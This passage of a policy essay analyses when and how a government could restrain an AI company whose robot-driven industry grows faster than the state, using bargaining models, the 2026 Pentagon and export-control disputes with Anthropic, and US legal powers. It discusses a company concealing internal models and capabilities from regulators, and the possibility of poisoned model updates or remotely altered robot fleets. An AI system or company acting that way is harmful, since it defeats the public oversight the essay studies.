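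Suppose *V* is 100, *b* is 15 and *p*₁ is 0.95. If *p*₂ is 0.60, the state loses 35 and gains 15 by waiting, so it acts now. If *p*₂ is 0.90, it loses only 5 by waiting and still gains 15, so it waits.

The cost of acting, *c*, cancels out of the comparison between acting now and acting later only if acting would be worthwhile in both periods. With *p*₂ at 0.60 and *c* between 60 and 80, acting later would not be worth the cost, so the state acts now, while doing so is still worthwhile. If *c* is above 80, the state does better to accept its payoff of 15 and never act.

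The company's doubling time affects the decision through *p*₂. Economists who study conflict often assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. On that assumption, a state with a 95% chance of winning starts out 19 times as strong as the company. If the state's strength stays constant while the company's doubles *n* times before the state's next opportunity to act, then *p*₂ = 19 / (19 + 2ⁿ). The table assumes that the next opportunity comes in a year.

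| Company's doubling time | *p*₂ after a year | Loss from waiting | State's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.005 | 95 | Act now |
| 3 months | 0.54 | 41 | Act now |
| 6 months | 0.83 | 12 | Wait |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 5 | Wait |
| 2 years | 0.93 | 2 | Wait |

Acting now and waiting are equally good for the state at a doubling time of a little over five months. The state therefore waits if the doubling time is roughly one year, as Davidson and Binder estimate for an automated economy. But the company in Davidson's scenario needs a one-month doubling time to outgrow the world, and at that speed a state that waited a year would have almost no chance left.

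A slow government should act sooner than a quick one. In this example, the state acts now if the company would double more than about 2.25 times before the next opportunity to act. If opportunities came only every two and a half years, the state should act immediately even against a company that doubled once a year.

A state that waits once may still act later. With a one-year doubling time, the yearly loss from waiting rises from about 5 to 8, then 12, then 16. A government that repeated the comparison every year would wait three times and then act, by which time its chance of prevailing would have fallen to 70%. The delay might be worth it, since the state would have collected *b* three times, but it would face a much higher risk of failure when it acted.

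All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real *V* or *b*. The calculation is useful mainly for working out whether a given fact favors acting early, late or not at all.

### What delays a government

Real officials would have to guess *p*₂. They can see products and building permits, but they may not know about a model that a company uses only internally, or how much of a factory runs without people. Suppose the company's doubling time falls to three months and officials find out six months later. By then the company has quadrupled, and the officials' chance of prevailing has fallen from 95% to 83%. The company also has reasons to overstate its robots' abilities to investors and understate them to regulators.

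Secrecy can also make a government act too early. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) considers states that invest in military strength. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the investor from making a large one, and peace prevails. If the investment is hidden, the investor may be tempted to build up its strength before the rival can stop it, and a rival that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence. A government facing a domestic company seems more likely to act too late than too early, because a court will ask it for evidence.

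Governments can move quickly when existing law gives them the power. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Washington barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models in June 2026, the same week the company released them. A new power, such as one to limit how many robots a firm may own, would need legislation and would then have to survive challenges in court. The US government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in late 1974, and the break-up took effect at the start of 1984. A company that doubled in size every year would grow about 500-fold in those nine years.

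Lobbying makes this worse, because the company benefits even if it only delays the decision. In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects the company to warn that disrupting its business would severely harm the economy, which would probably be true. If the company doubled every three months and this warning delayed a vote by a year, the state's chance would fall from 95% to 54%.

Dependence raises both *b* and *c*. After Trump's quarrel with Musk, for example, officials found most SpaceX contracts too critical to cut. If officials expect to become more dependent, they should act sooner, because any rise in *c* adds to the loss from waiting. But they would have to accept a visible disruption now to prevent a worse one that their successors might face, so they may wait until *c* is too high for any action to be worthwhile.

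Some officials may not want to act. Powell shows that a ruling faction concerned with its own share of the country's resources may go to war when peace would be better for the country as a whole. Conversely, a government could leave a company alone when the country would be better off if it intervened. A president who expected the company's money or robots to help him stay in power would not count a fall in *p*₂ as a loss. The next president might see it as a loss, but would face a stronger company.

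The fear of falling behind another country can outweigh all of this. If a takeover stopped the company's growth for a year while a rival's industry doubled, the home country's strength relative to that rival would halve. Keeping the company running would therefore be worth much more. If *b* were 40 instead of 15, the state would wait even with *p*₂ at 0.60. Two rival governments could each let a company outgrow their control because each was worried about the other's company.

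### Promises a company could make credible

A company that wanted to be left alone could agree to become less powerful. Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this more often. He extends the usual two-period model by letting the two sides negotiate over military resources as well as territory. In this model war never happens, however large or rapid the expected shift in power, because a state doesn't have to be trusted not to use missiles it has given up.

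One of Chadefaux's historical examples is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. In a less encouraging example, France pulled its troops back 10 kilometres along the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it four days later.

He also explains why such bargains can fail even when both sides are fully informed, and his reasons apply well to an AI company. One is third parties, because a limit that made the company safer for its own government would also weaken the country against its rivals. Another is domestic politics, because the officials who negotiate may want the company to be strong. A third is that it is easier to give up something that has only military uses. Unlike a missile, a robot factory produces profits as well as latent military power, so the company can't give up one without the other.

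Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that a company would also face. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial after a great gain in power, so a $10 billion fine wouldn't restrain a company that expected to own trillions of dollars' worth of machines. Intentions can also change, because new people take over or because power changes those who hold it. Patell and Guest therefore distinguish promises that carry a penalty if broken, such as damage to a country's reputation, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action very difficult or impossible.

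**Inspection** lets a government see a company's growth, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, seeing it perfectly is enough to keep the peace. But inspection also exposes secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. Inspectors who learned where a company's power lines ran and who held its software keys would know how to shut it down. The company would dislike that, but the knowledge would raise *p*₂ and so reduce the government's need to act early.

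Robot factories would be hard to inspect because a plant that makes robots for warehouses could also make them for an army. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes a similar problem with fermenters, which could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas missile silos are large and obvious. The paper, which is about limits on training AI, also points out that inspectors who find a banned model after somebody has copied it have given no useful warning. If a company doubled every three months, its inspectors would have to report within weeks for their warning to be useful.

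**Embedded government staff** could report faster, since they would be in the building every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at power plants. Staff who spend years at one site may come to see things as the company does, so they would need to rotate and answer to someone outside the company. They would be more effective if they controlled something the company needed. For example, the company's robots might accept a software update only if a government official had also signed it.

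Divided ownership would put the AI developer, the robot factories and the explosives plants under separate owners, so that no single management could convert all three to military use. This would work against an ordinary conglomerate, but less well against a company with a monopoly on frontier AI, because the other owners would all depend on its systems and might do what it told them. Later mergers could also undo the division, so the government would have to be strong enough to block them.

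**Limits on what the company builds** come closest to Chadefaux's bargain. A ban on making explosives would leave most civilian business alone and add months or years to any conversion. A limit on the rate of growth may not keep the state waiting for long. In the example above, a cap of two doublings a year would keep the state's chance at 83% after one year, high enough for it to wait, but the chance would fall to 54% in the second year. A lasting deal would need a ceiling on the company's total capacity, or a state whose strength grew as fast as the company's. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by handing over part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others take territory in compensation. A company could do this by giving the army some of its robots, as long as it kept no hidden control over them.

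Mild government pressure may help officials judge whether a company's cooperation is sincere. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a game-theoretic article on rising states, finds that limited containment makes cooperation a more believable sign of good intentions, because it reduces the incentive to fake cooperation. But Peter Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* finds that a state that gets better at slowing a rival through low-level conflict can end up worse off, because the rival changes its behaviour in response. A company that expected regulators to slow it down might move its most important work out of their sight.

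The government could also make a commitment of its own. Fearon observes that if the declining side could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to increased demands, it wouldn't have to fight now. For example, a law might require the government to take control automatically once a company had more than a fixed number of robots. But a company near the limit would lobby to raise it, and Congress could do so by an ordinary vote.

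### The interventions of 2025 and 2026

The theory does not fit the American interventions of these two years well. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a software contract, not the company's future strength. Officials concerned about future strength would have worried more about SpaceX, but it kept winning federal contracts.

Worry about Anthropic's future power doesn't explain the export controls of June 2026 either. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed the way the company had handled weaknesses in its models. The government lifted the controls before the end of the month, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic was still growing, so a government worried about its future power would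 have had no reason to lift them.

The Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation is closer to what Fearon describes, because officials feared the terms they might later have to accept. But a second supplier could remove that fear. A government that limited a cooperative company's purchases of robots or machine tools purely because of a growth forecast would be stronger evidence for the theory.

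## Controls short of ownership

No American law lets officials limit a company's robots or machine tools on the grounds that the company might grow too strong. A government that wanted to do so in 2026 would have to use laws Congress passed for other purposes, such as keeping spies out of military computers, filling urgent defence orders or protecting competition. The laws that can be used most quickly apply mostly to AI models, while those that apply to factories tend to take longer. Officials outside Washington hold some of the most useful powers.

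### Contracts and blacklisting

An agency that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. Federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience. The supplier can claim payment for work it has done but can rarely force the agency to continue the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling that went mostly in the company's favour.

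The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it used two different laws to do so.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of a federal agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
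| What it protects | Sensitive military computer systems | The agency's information technology |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also requires notice and a chance to reply, but an agency head can postpone both in an emergency (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). No judge has to approve the decision in advance.

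Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on 24 February and signed the formal determination a week later, on 3 March. When he delivered the ultimatum, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's worries were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

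Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have done far more damage than the designation, because Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for much of its computing power, and both sell to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a boycott. The designation only kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them. The 2018 law also provides for broader exclusion orders, but the government had not issued one as of the spring, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

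Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that it might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the designation under the older law within weeks, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, quotes the D.C. Circuit judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

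On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had dropped its most alarming argument, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, so it can't switch the model off or read what soldiers type into it. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that Anthropic itself was untrustworthy, based largely on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon.

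In Lin's reading, the 2010 law is about covert sabotage, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures, and found that the official negotiating the contract had written the risk assessment, a job the Pentagon's own rules assign to its intelligence chief. She concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, report that she entered final judgment and struck down the designation.

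On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Under those definitions, a supplier that builds limits into its product and refuses to remove them is a supply-chain risk, even if its motives are good.

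Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A military that wants current AI has to keep accepting new versions, and the supplier decides how each one behaves. The majority added that Claude's restrictions had already blocked government users more than once. Lin had considered an incident of this kind unimportant because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem.

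The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who points out that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had been campaigning for AI safety for years. The Pentagon acted against the company only when the negotiations failed. That timeline is good evidence of a contract dispute, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon feared sabotage, and Michael's friendly email suggests that he didn't fear it.

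Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate", which ends a list that includes sabotage, must refer to something deceptive. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, disagrees. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Both are right about the consequences. The uncertainty is real, but nearly every software company updates its products and enforces its licences, so the majority's definition covers most of the industry.

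On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

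The majority's reasoning would fit a robot maker better than it fits Anthropic. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon is already running, but a manufacturer that controlled the software on a million robots could change them all overnight. The 2018 law also covers devices with embedded computers, which would include any robots the army bought. But a designation only stops the government and its contractors from using the product, so it would leave the factories running, as a cancelled contract would. The boycott Hegseth announced, which had no legal basis, would have hurt a robot maker much more by cutting it off from suppliers of chips, steel and machinery.

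### Export control

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company gives a sensitive technology to foreigners, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. It doesn't have to write a general rule first. In August 2022 the government told the chip designer Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using them, and the models became unavailable to everyone, including Americans. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the ban. An online service has its customers' email addresses and payment card details but usually no record of their citizenship, and checking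 millions of passports takes far longer than switching a model off.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. Because the complaint was about weaknesses in the models, the obvious way for Anthropic to get the order lifted was to convince the Commerce Department that it had dealt with them. An order like this gives officials a strong bargaining position, because the company loses sales every day the order is in force.

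A company would also find it hard to fight such an order in court. Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary rules under which judges review agency decisions, so a company can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the department has exceeded its powers. Anthropic might have been able to make the second argument, because someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and the department's earlier advice on cloud computing did not treat remote use of software as an export. But a lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted longer than the 18 days the order was in force.

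Export controls also cover physical goods, including advanced machine tools, equipment for making carbon fibre, and chipmaking machinery. Officials could use them to stop an AI company from equipping plants abroad or sharing robot designs with its foreign engineers. They have much less effect on a factory in Texas that uses American workers and robots and sells its output to its owner. The controls might even speed up the concentration of industry that worried the government, because they would keep the best machines at home. They would affect such a company mainly by reducing its revenue, since a company that pays for its factories by selling AI can't easily do without foreign customers.

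### Compulsory orders

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act usually come from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, and they bind a company only for things it normally supplies. The rules generally give the company two or three weeks to accept or reject an order, and less in an emergency. The Act protects the company if other customers sue over late orders. After the Vietnam War, Eastern Air Lines sued the planemaker McDonnell Douglas over dozens of late airliners. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Act could excuse the delays even where officials had asked informally for military work to come first.

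Lin, like Amodei, saw a contradiction between Hegseth's threats to use the Act and to blacklist the company, and she treated it as evidence that he didn't expect sabotage. An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected supplier to train the next model.

Whether the Act would have worked depends on what Hegseth wanted. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could have ordered the existing model and demanded that Anthropic drop the two clauses. Anthropic could have answered that companies may reject orders from buyers who won't accept their regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon had also wanted Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, Anthropic would have had to train a different model, and the rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't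 supply. No court has decided how these rules apply to AI.

Compulsory orders suit factories much better. In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made before. GM was already preparing to build them with a smaller firm, Ventec, and they delivered 30,000 in about five months. An industrial AI company might receive similar orders for drones or explosives. Filling them would supply the government but also give the company experience in making weapons.

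The Act's power to allocate materials is more useful for restraining a company. The president can direct scarce goods to national defence, and can control how the civilian market distributes them if they are critical and the military can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption elsewhere. Binder expects an industrial build-out to begin with such shortages. A president could then send machine tools and transformers to military projects and leave the AI company waiting. No other existing power comes as close to limiting industrial growth. Companies that lost their supplies would go to court, but judges have usually deferred to presidents about what defence requires.

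The Defense Production Act also allows the government to demand reports and inspect a company's records and premises. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make AI developers report on the training of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the power didn't depend on it. Officials could use it to ask how many robots a company owned, how fast the number was growing and how much electricity the robots used. They would need to show a connection with national defence, which would not be hard if the robots could carry weapons.

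The Defense Production Act doesn't plainly permit the government to seize a company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The remaining powers cover contracts, materials, loans and information. The government may install its own equipment in a private plant, but this falls short of taking over the plant. Lawyers could argue that an order covering all of a factory's output for years amounts to control of the factory, but the managers and shareholders would stay, and the government would have to pay. Most of the Act is also temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

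The penalty for wilfully disobeying a priority order is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial, but executives would take prison more seriously. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to comply.

### Land, power and licences

Factories, unlike models, need building sites, electricity, water and pollution permits. A large plant usually needs an air permit before construction starts, and federal law gives the permitting authority up to a year to decide on a complete application. Delay favors the government because the company has to wait for approval before it can build. An AI company could not double its number of factories every month if each permit took a year.

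State and local bodies make most of these decisions, and they often want the investment. In Memphis, xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines before it had an air permit. An environmental group counted up to 35 of them. Local officials accepted that temporary equipment was exempt, and in July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. In Texas, residents around SpaceX's launch site voted 212 to 6 in May 2025 to turn the area into a city called Starbase. Most of the voters had ties to SpaceX and the first mayor was a company vice-president, so the city's planning department would give little help to a federal official worried about SpaceX's industrial power.

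A company can start building and still lack electricity, because connecting a very large user to the grid often takes years. Utilities and state regulators control most of these connections, and the federal energy regulator has little authority over the main Texas grid. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users to be ready to cut their demand in a grid emergency. The law is meant for power shortages, but the equipment for disconnecting a factory would be in place if a government wanted to use it against a disobedient company. A company can avoid much of this control by generating its own power, as xAI did with its turbines.

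Washington has more direct control over rockets and radio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and must consider national security and foreign policy as well as safety. It can halt a launch immediately. After a Starship broke up over the Caribbean in January 2025, the FAA grounded the rocket for about six weeks. A longer ban would badly damage a company that relied on satellites, but in SpaceX's case it would also damage the government.

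The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellite networks such as Starlink and must approve most devices with a radio before anyone can sell them. That would include almost every humanoid robot. In a national emergency, the president can also close radio stations or put them under government control, and the legal term "station" is broad enough to cover satellites. These powers would hamper a dispersed fleet more than a production line, because robots inside a factory can use cables or stored instructions instead of radio.

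The US government's control over chips is strong for now, but indirect, because an American company doesn't need a licence to buy AI chips at home. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give other buyers priority, or press Taiwan and the Netherlands to delay shipments of chips and chipmaking machines. A company that owned a working chip plant would be much less exposed to these measures, though it would still need ASML's lithography machines and the people who maintain them.

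### Mergers and monopolies

If Davidson's company bought other firms to get its starting stock of physical capital, it would face merger review. Buyers must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of most large acquisitions and wait an initial 30 days. If the agencies want more information, the review can take a year or so. To block a merger, they have to persuade a court that it may substantially lessen competition.

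That test has little to do with military power. If SpaceX and Tesla had agreed to merge, the agencies would have asked whether a rocket company and a carmaker competed with each other, which they mostly don't. That the combined company could turn car plants into missile plants isn't a recognised reason to block a merger between American firms. A separate committee reviews deals for national security, but only if they involve foreign investors.

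Merger review mostly doesn't cover growth through construction. A company that builds a factory hasn't acquired a competitor, and the law exempts ordinary purchases of new equipment. The company Davidson describes grows mostly through its own machines, so the agencies would have nothing to review after its first round of purchases.

Monopoly law could also restrain the company. It prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, though not simply owning the best AI. If the company bought most of the world's AI chips mainly to deny them to competitors, prosecutors would have a reasonable case, and a court could order it to share chips or sell factories. But such cases can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies only in September 2025. The judge declined to make Google sell its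 Chrome browser, partly because competition from AI had changed the market during the case.

### Licensing and inspection

Congress could create a power specifically to control AI companies. By late 2026 several members were trying to regulate frontier AI, but none had succeeded. Eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

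One of the best-known proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and pay for independent audits. It would also have replaced varying state rules with uniform national ones.

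By December there were three main proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
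- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. The government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

All three are about AI models, so a company on Davidson's path could avoid some of their effect. The MONITOR Act would require approval when a developer releases a model. A company that used its best AI only in its own factories might never need that approval, unless the final law counted internal use as release. The SAFE AI Act would do more, because resident evaluators would see internal models, and slower progress in AI would probably slow the design of better robots. But a company could keep making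 copies of a robot that already worked even if its AI stopped improving.

A version that covered industry might require a licence to own more than a certain number of general-purpose robots, and require inspections of factories as well as data centres. It would also affect carmakers and warehouse companies, which would lobby against it. Even the narrower SAFE AI Act would be slow to take effect, since most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

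### Speed against growth

The table compares some of these timescales with two possible doubling times for the economy: one year, which Davidson and Binder expect of an automated economy, and three months.

| Tool | Time taken | Growth if the company doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order (Anthropic, launch to order) | 3 days | 1% | 2% |
| Blacklisting (Anthropic, ultimatum to designation) | 7 days | 1% | 5% |
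| Defense Production Act order (time to accept or reject) | Up to 3 weeks | 4% | 17% |
| SAFE AI Act (passage to start of most measures) | 18 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| Monopoly case (Google search, lawsuit to remedy) | 4.9 years | 29-fold | Beyond any sensible estimate |

Blacklisting and export orders would work fast enough against either company, but they restrict its sales and models. Monopoly cases could break up its factories but would come far too late. A new licensing law might be in time for the slower company if Congress passed it before the growth began. Of the existing powers, allocation under the Defense Production Act best combines speed with power over industry. Control over permits and grid connections could be just as effective, as long as the company still needed them.

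An official who used these powers to contain a company would also have to give a lawful reason. An agency can refuse an air permit to protect air quality, but not to limit how many robots the applicant owns. Hegseth's angry posts and Michael's friendly email helped Anthropic win before Judge Lin in California because they made the government's stated reason look like a cover for another one. A more disciplined government would leave less evidence, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that some judges would defer to it anyway, at least during a war.

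The company's growth would weaken most of these powers. A new factory needs a grid connection, and machine tools and chips from other companies, all of which officials can withhold. Once the company has its own power plants, tool works and chip plant, officials have much less to withhold. The powers therefore work best early, but at that stage the company looks like an ordinary employer and officials are competing to attract it.

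## State ownership and seizure

A government that controls a company's board can order the managers to stop building a factory, and the order is just as valid if the company generates its own power and makes its own chips. Ownership therefore avoids the main weakness of permits and export controls, which have less effect on a company that supplies itself. But a government can own shares without controlling the board, and the staff and machines may not obey a board it does control.

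### Shares, vetoes and votes

A minority stake is the mildest form of state ownership. The government gets part of the profits and some votes, but the other shareholders can outvote it. In August 2025 the US government became the largest single shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with 9.9% of the shares. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government received 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, much of it in grants it had already promised Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

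The government had more influence over Intel than these terms suggest, because Trump could put pressure on the company as president even before the government owned any shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that before the deal he had called for Intel to fire its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who then hurried to the White House to repair relations.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, regardless of how many other shares the holder owns. The US government got one in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the company. The veto reportedly covers attempts to move US Steel's legal home abroad, cut planned investment or relocate jobs (Harrell 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). The share pays no dividend, according to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*.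 US Steel's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards.

Within months, US Steel announced that it would pause production at its Granite City plant in Illinois but keep paying the workers. Trump used the golden share to block the pause. A veto, normally a power only to prevent things, thus kept a plant running that the managers wanted to idle.

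A golden share in an industrial AI company could let a government veto the construction of explosives plants, the sale of robots abroad or changes to the software keys. It would cost little and leave the managers in charge of everything else. But officials can't veto a decision they don't know about, and they would have to get the share first. Harrell notes that Nippon Steel could have abandoned the purchase rather than accept the condition. Washington wouldn't have that leverage over an American AI company building its own factories, because there would be no foreign takeover to approve. In Europe, the EU's highest court has also repeatedly struck down golden shares that deter investors from other member states, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains.

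Many technology companies also separate votes from profits. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the stock but controls 61% of the votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit with 26% of the stock can appoint the whole board. Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing go further. A company owned by the founders would hold a "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust would hold a "Class T" share that lets it appoint most of the directors. Neither share would carry any claim on Anthropic's profits or assets.

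A government could own half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and still have only about a quarter of the votes. It could also take the two special shares and control the company while owning almost none of its economic value.

### Forty companies

American governments have owned parts of companies before, usually to rescue them. By the mid-1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, held stakes in about half of the nation's banks. Since the 1950s, Harrell writes, the federal government has mostly taken stakes during bailouts and sold them once the crisis passed, as it did with General Motors after 2009.

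The US government has no planned end for the stakes it took in companies in 2025 and 2026. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, counted 12 such companies in February 2026 and found that the government was the largest shareholder in most of them. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, put the number at 40 by October. Klaassen uses the same figure in November and describes the stakes as "bids for control".

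The figure of 40 presumably comes from Cato's dashboard, which also counts warrants (rights to buy shares later) and deals that the government has announced but not completed. It excludes loans and grants that come without shares. Some of the stakes are tiny. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to hand over a stake of about 1%.

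The US government has mostly bought into companies that it wanted to strengthen. When it invested in Intel, the company was struggling and its new plant in Ohio was years late. The Pentagon arranged to own 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output and promised to buy its magnets. These deals are good evidence that Washington no longer regards state ownership as taboo, but weak evidence that it would use ownership to restrain a company that had grown too strong.

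They also depend on the companies' consent. Harrell finds that almost no law expressly lets the government demand shares in return for a grant or contract, but that several laws are broad enough to permit this if the company agrees. A company that has agreed is unlikely to sue. In its deal with Intel, the government paid out grants early and released Intel from most of its obligations under them. Harrell thinks this broke the spirit of the law that funded the grants. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, call such measures "unusual and occasionally illegal".

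A government that owns shares in a company still has to decide how to use them. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, favours government stakes that serve public purposes. It criticises the 2008 bank rescues because officials negotiated each deal separately, set no specific rules for how the banks should use the money, and had no consistent idea of how the government should behave as a shareholder.

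### The talks with AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed a report that his administration was considering stakes in the leading AI companies. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could pay some of the returns to American households.

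That week Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, had proposed a much larger measure, a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock into a public wealth fund. Trump said that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics, though Trump was discussing voluntary stakes (Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026)). David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but blamed AI executives for its appeal, saying they had talked up the dangers of AI without explaining its benefits (Fortune (2026)).

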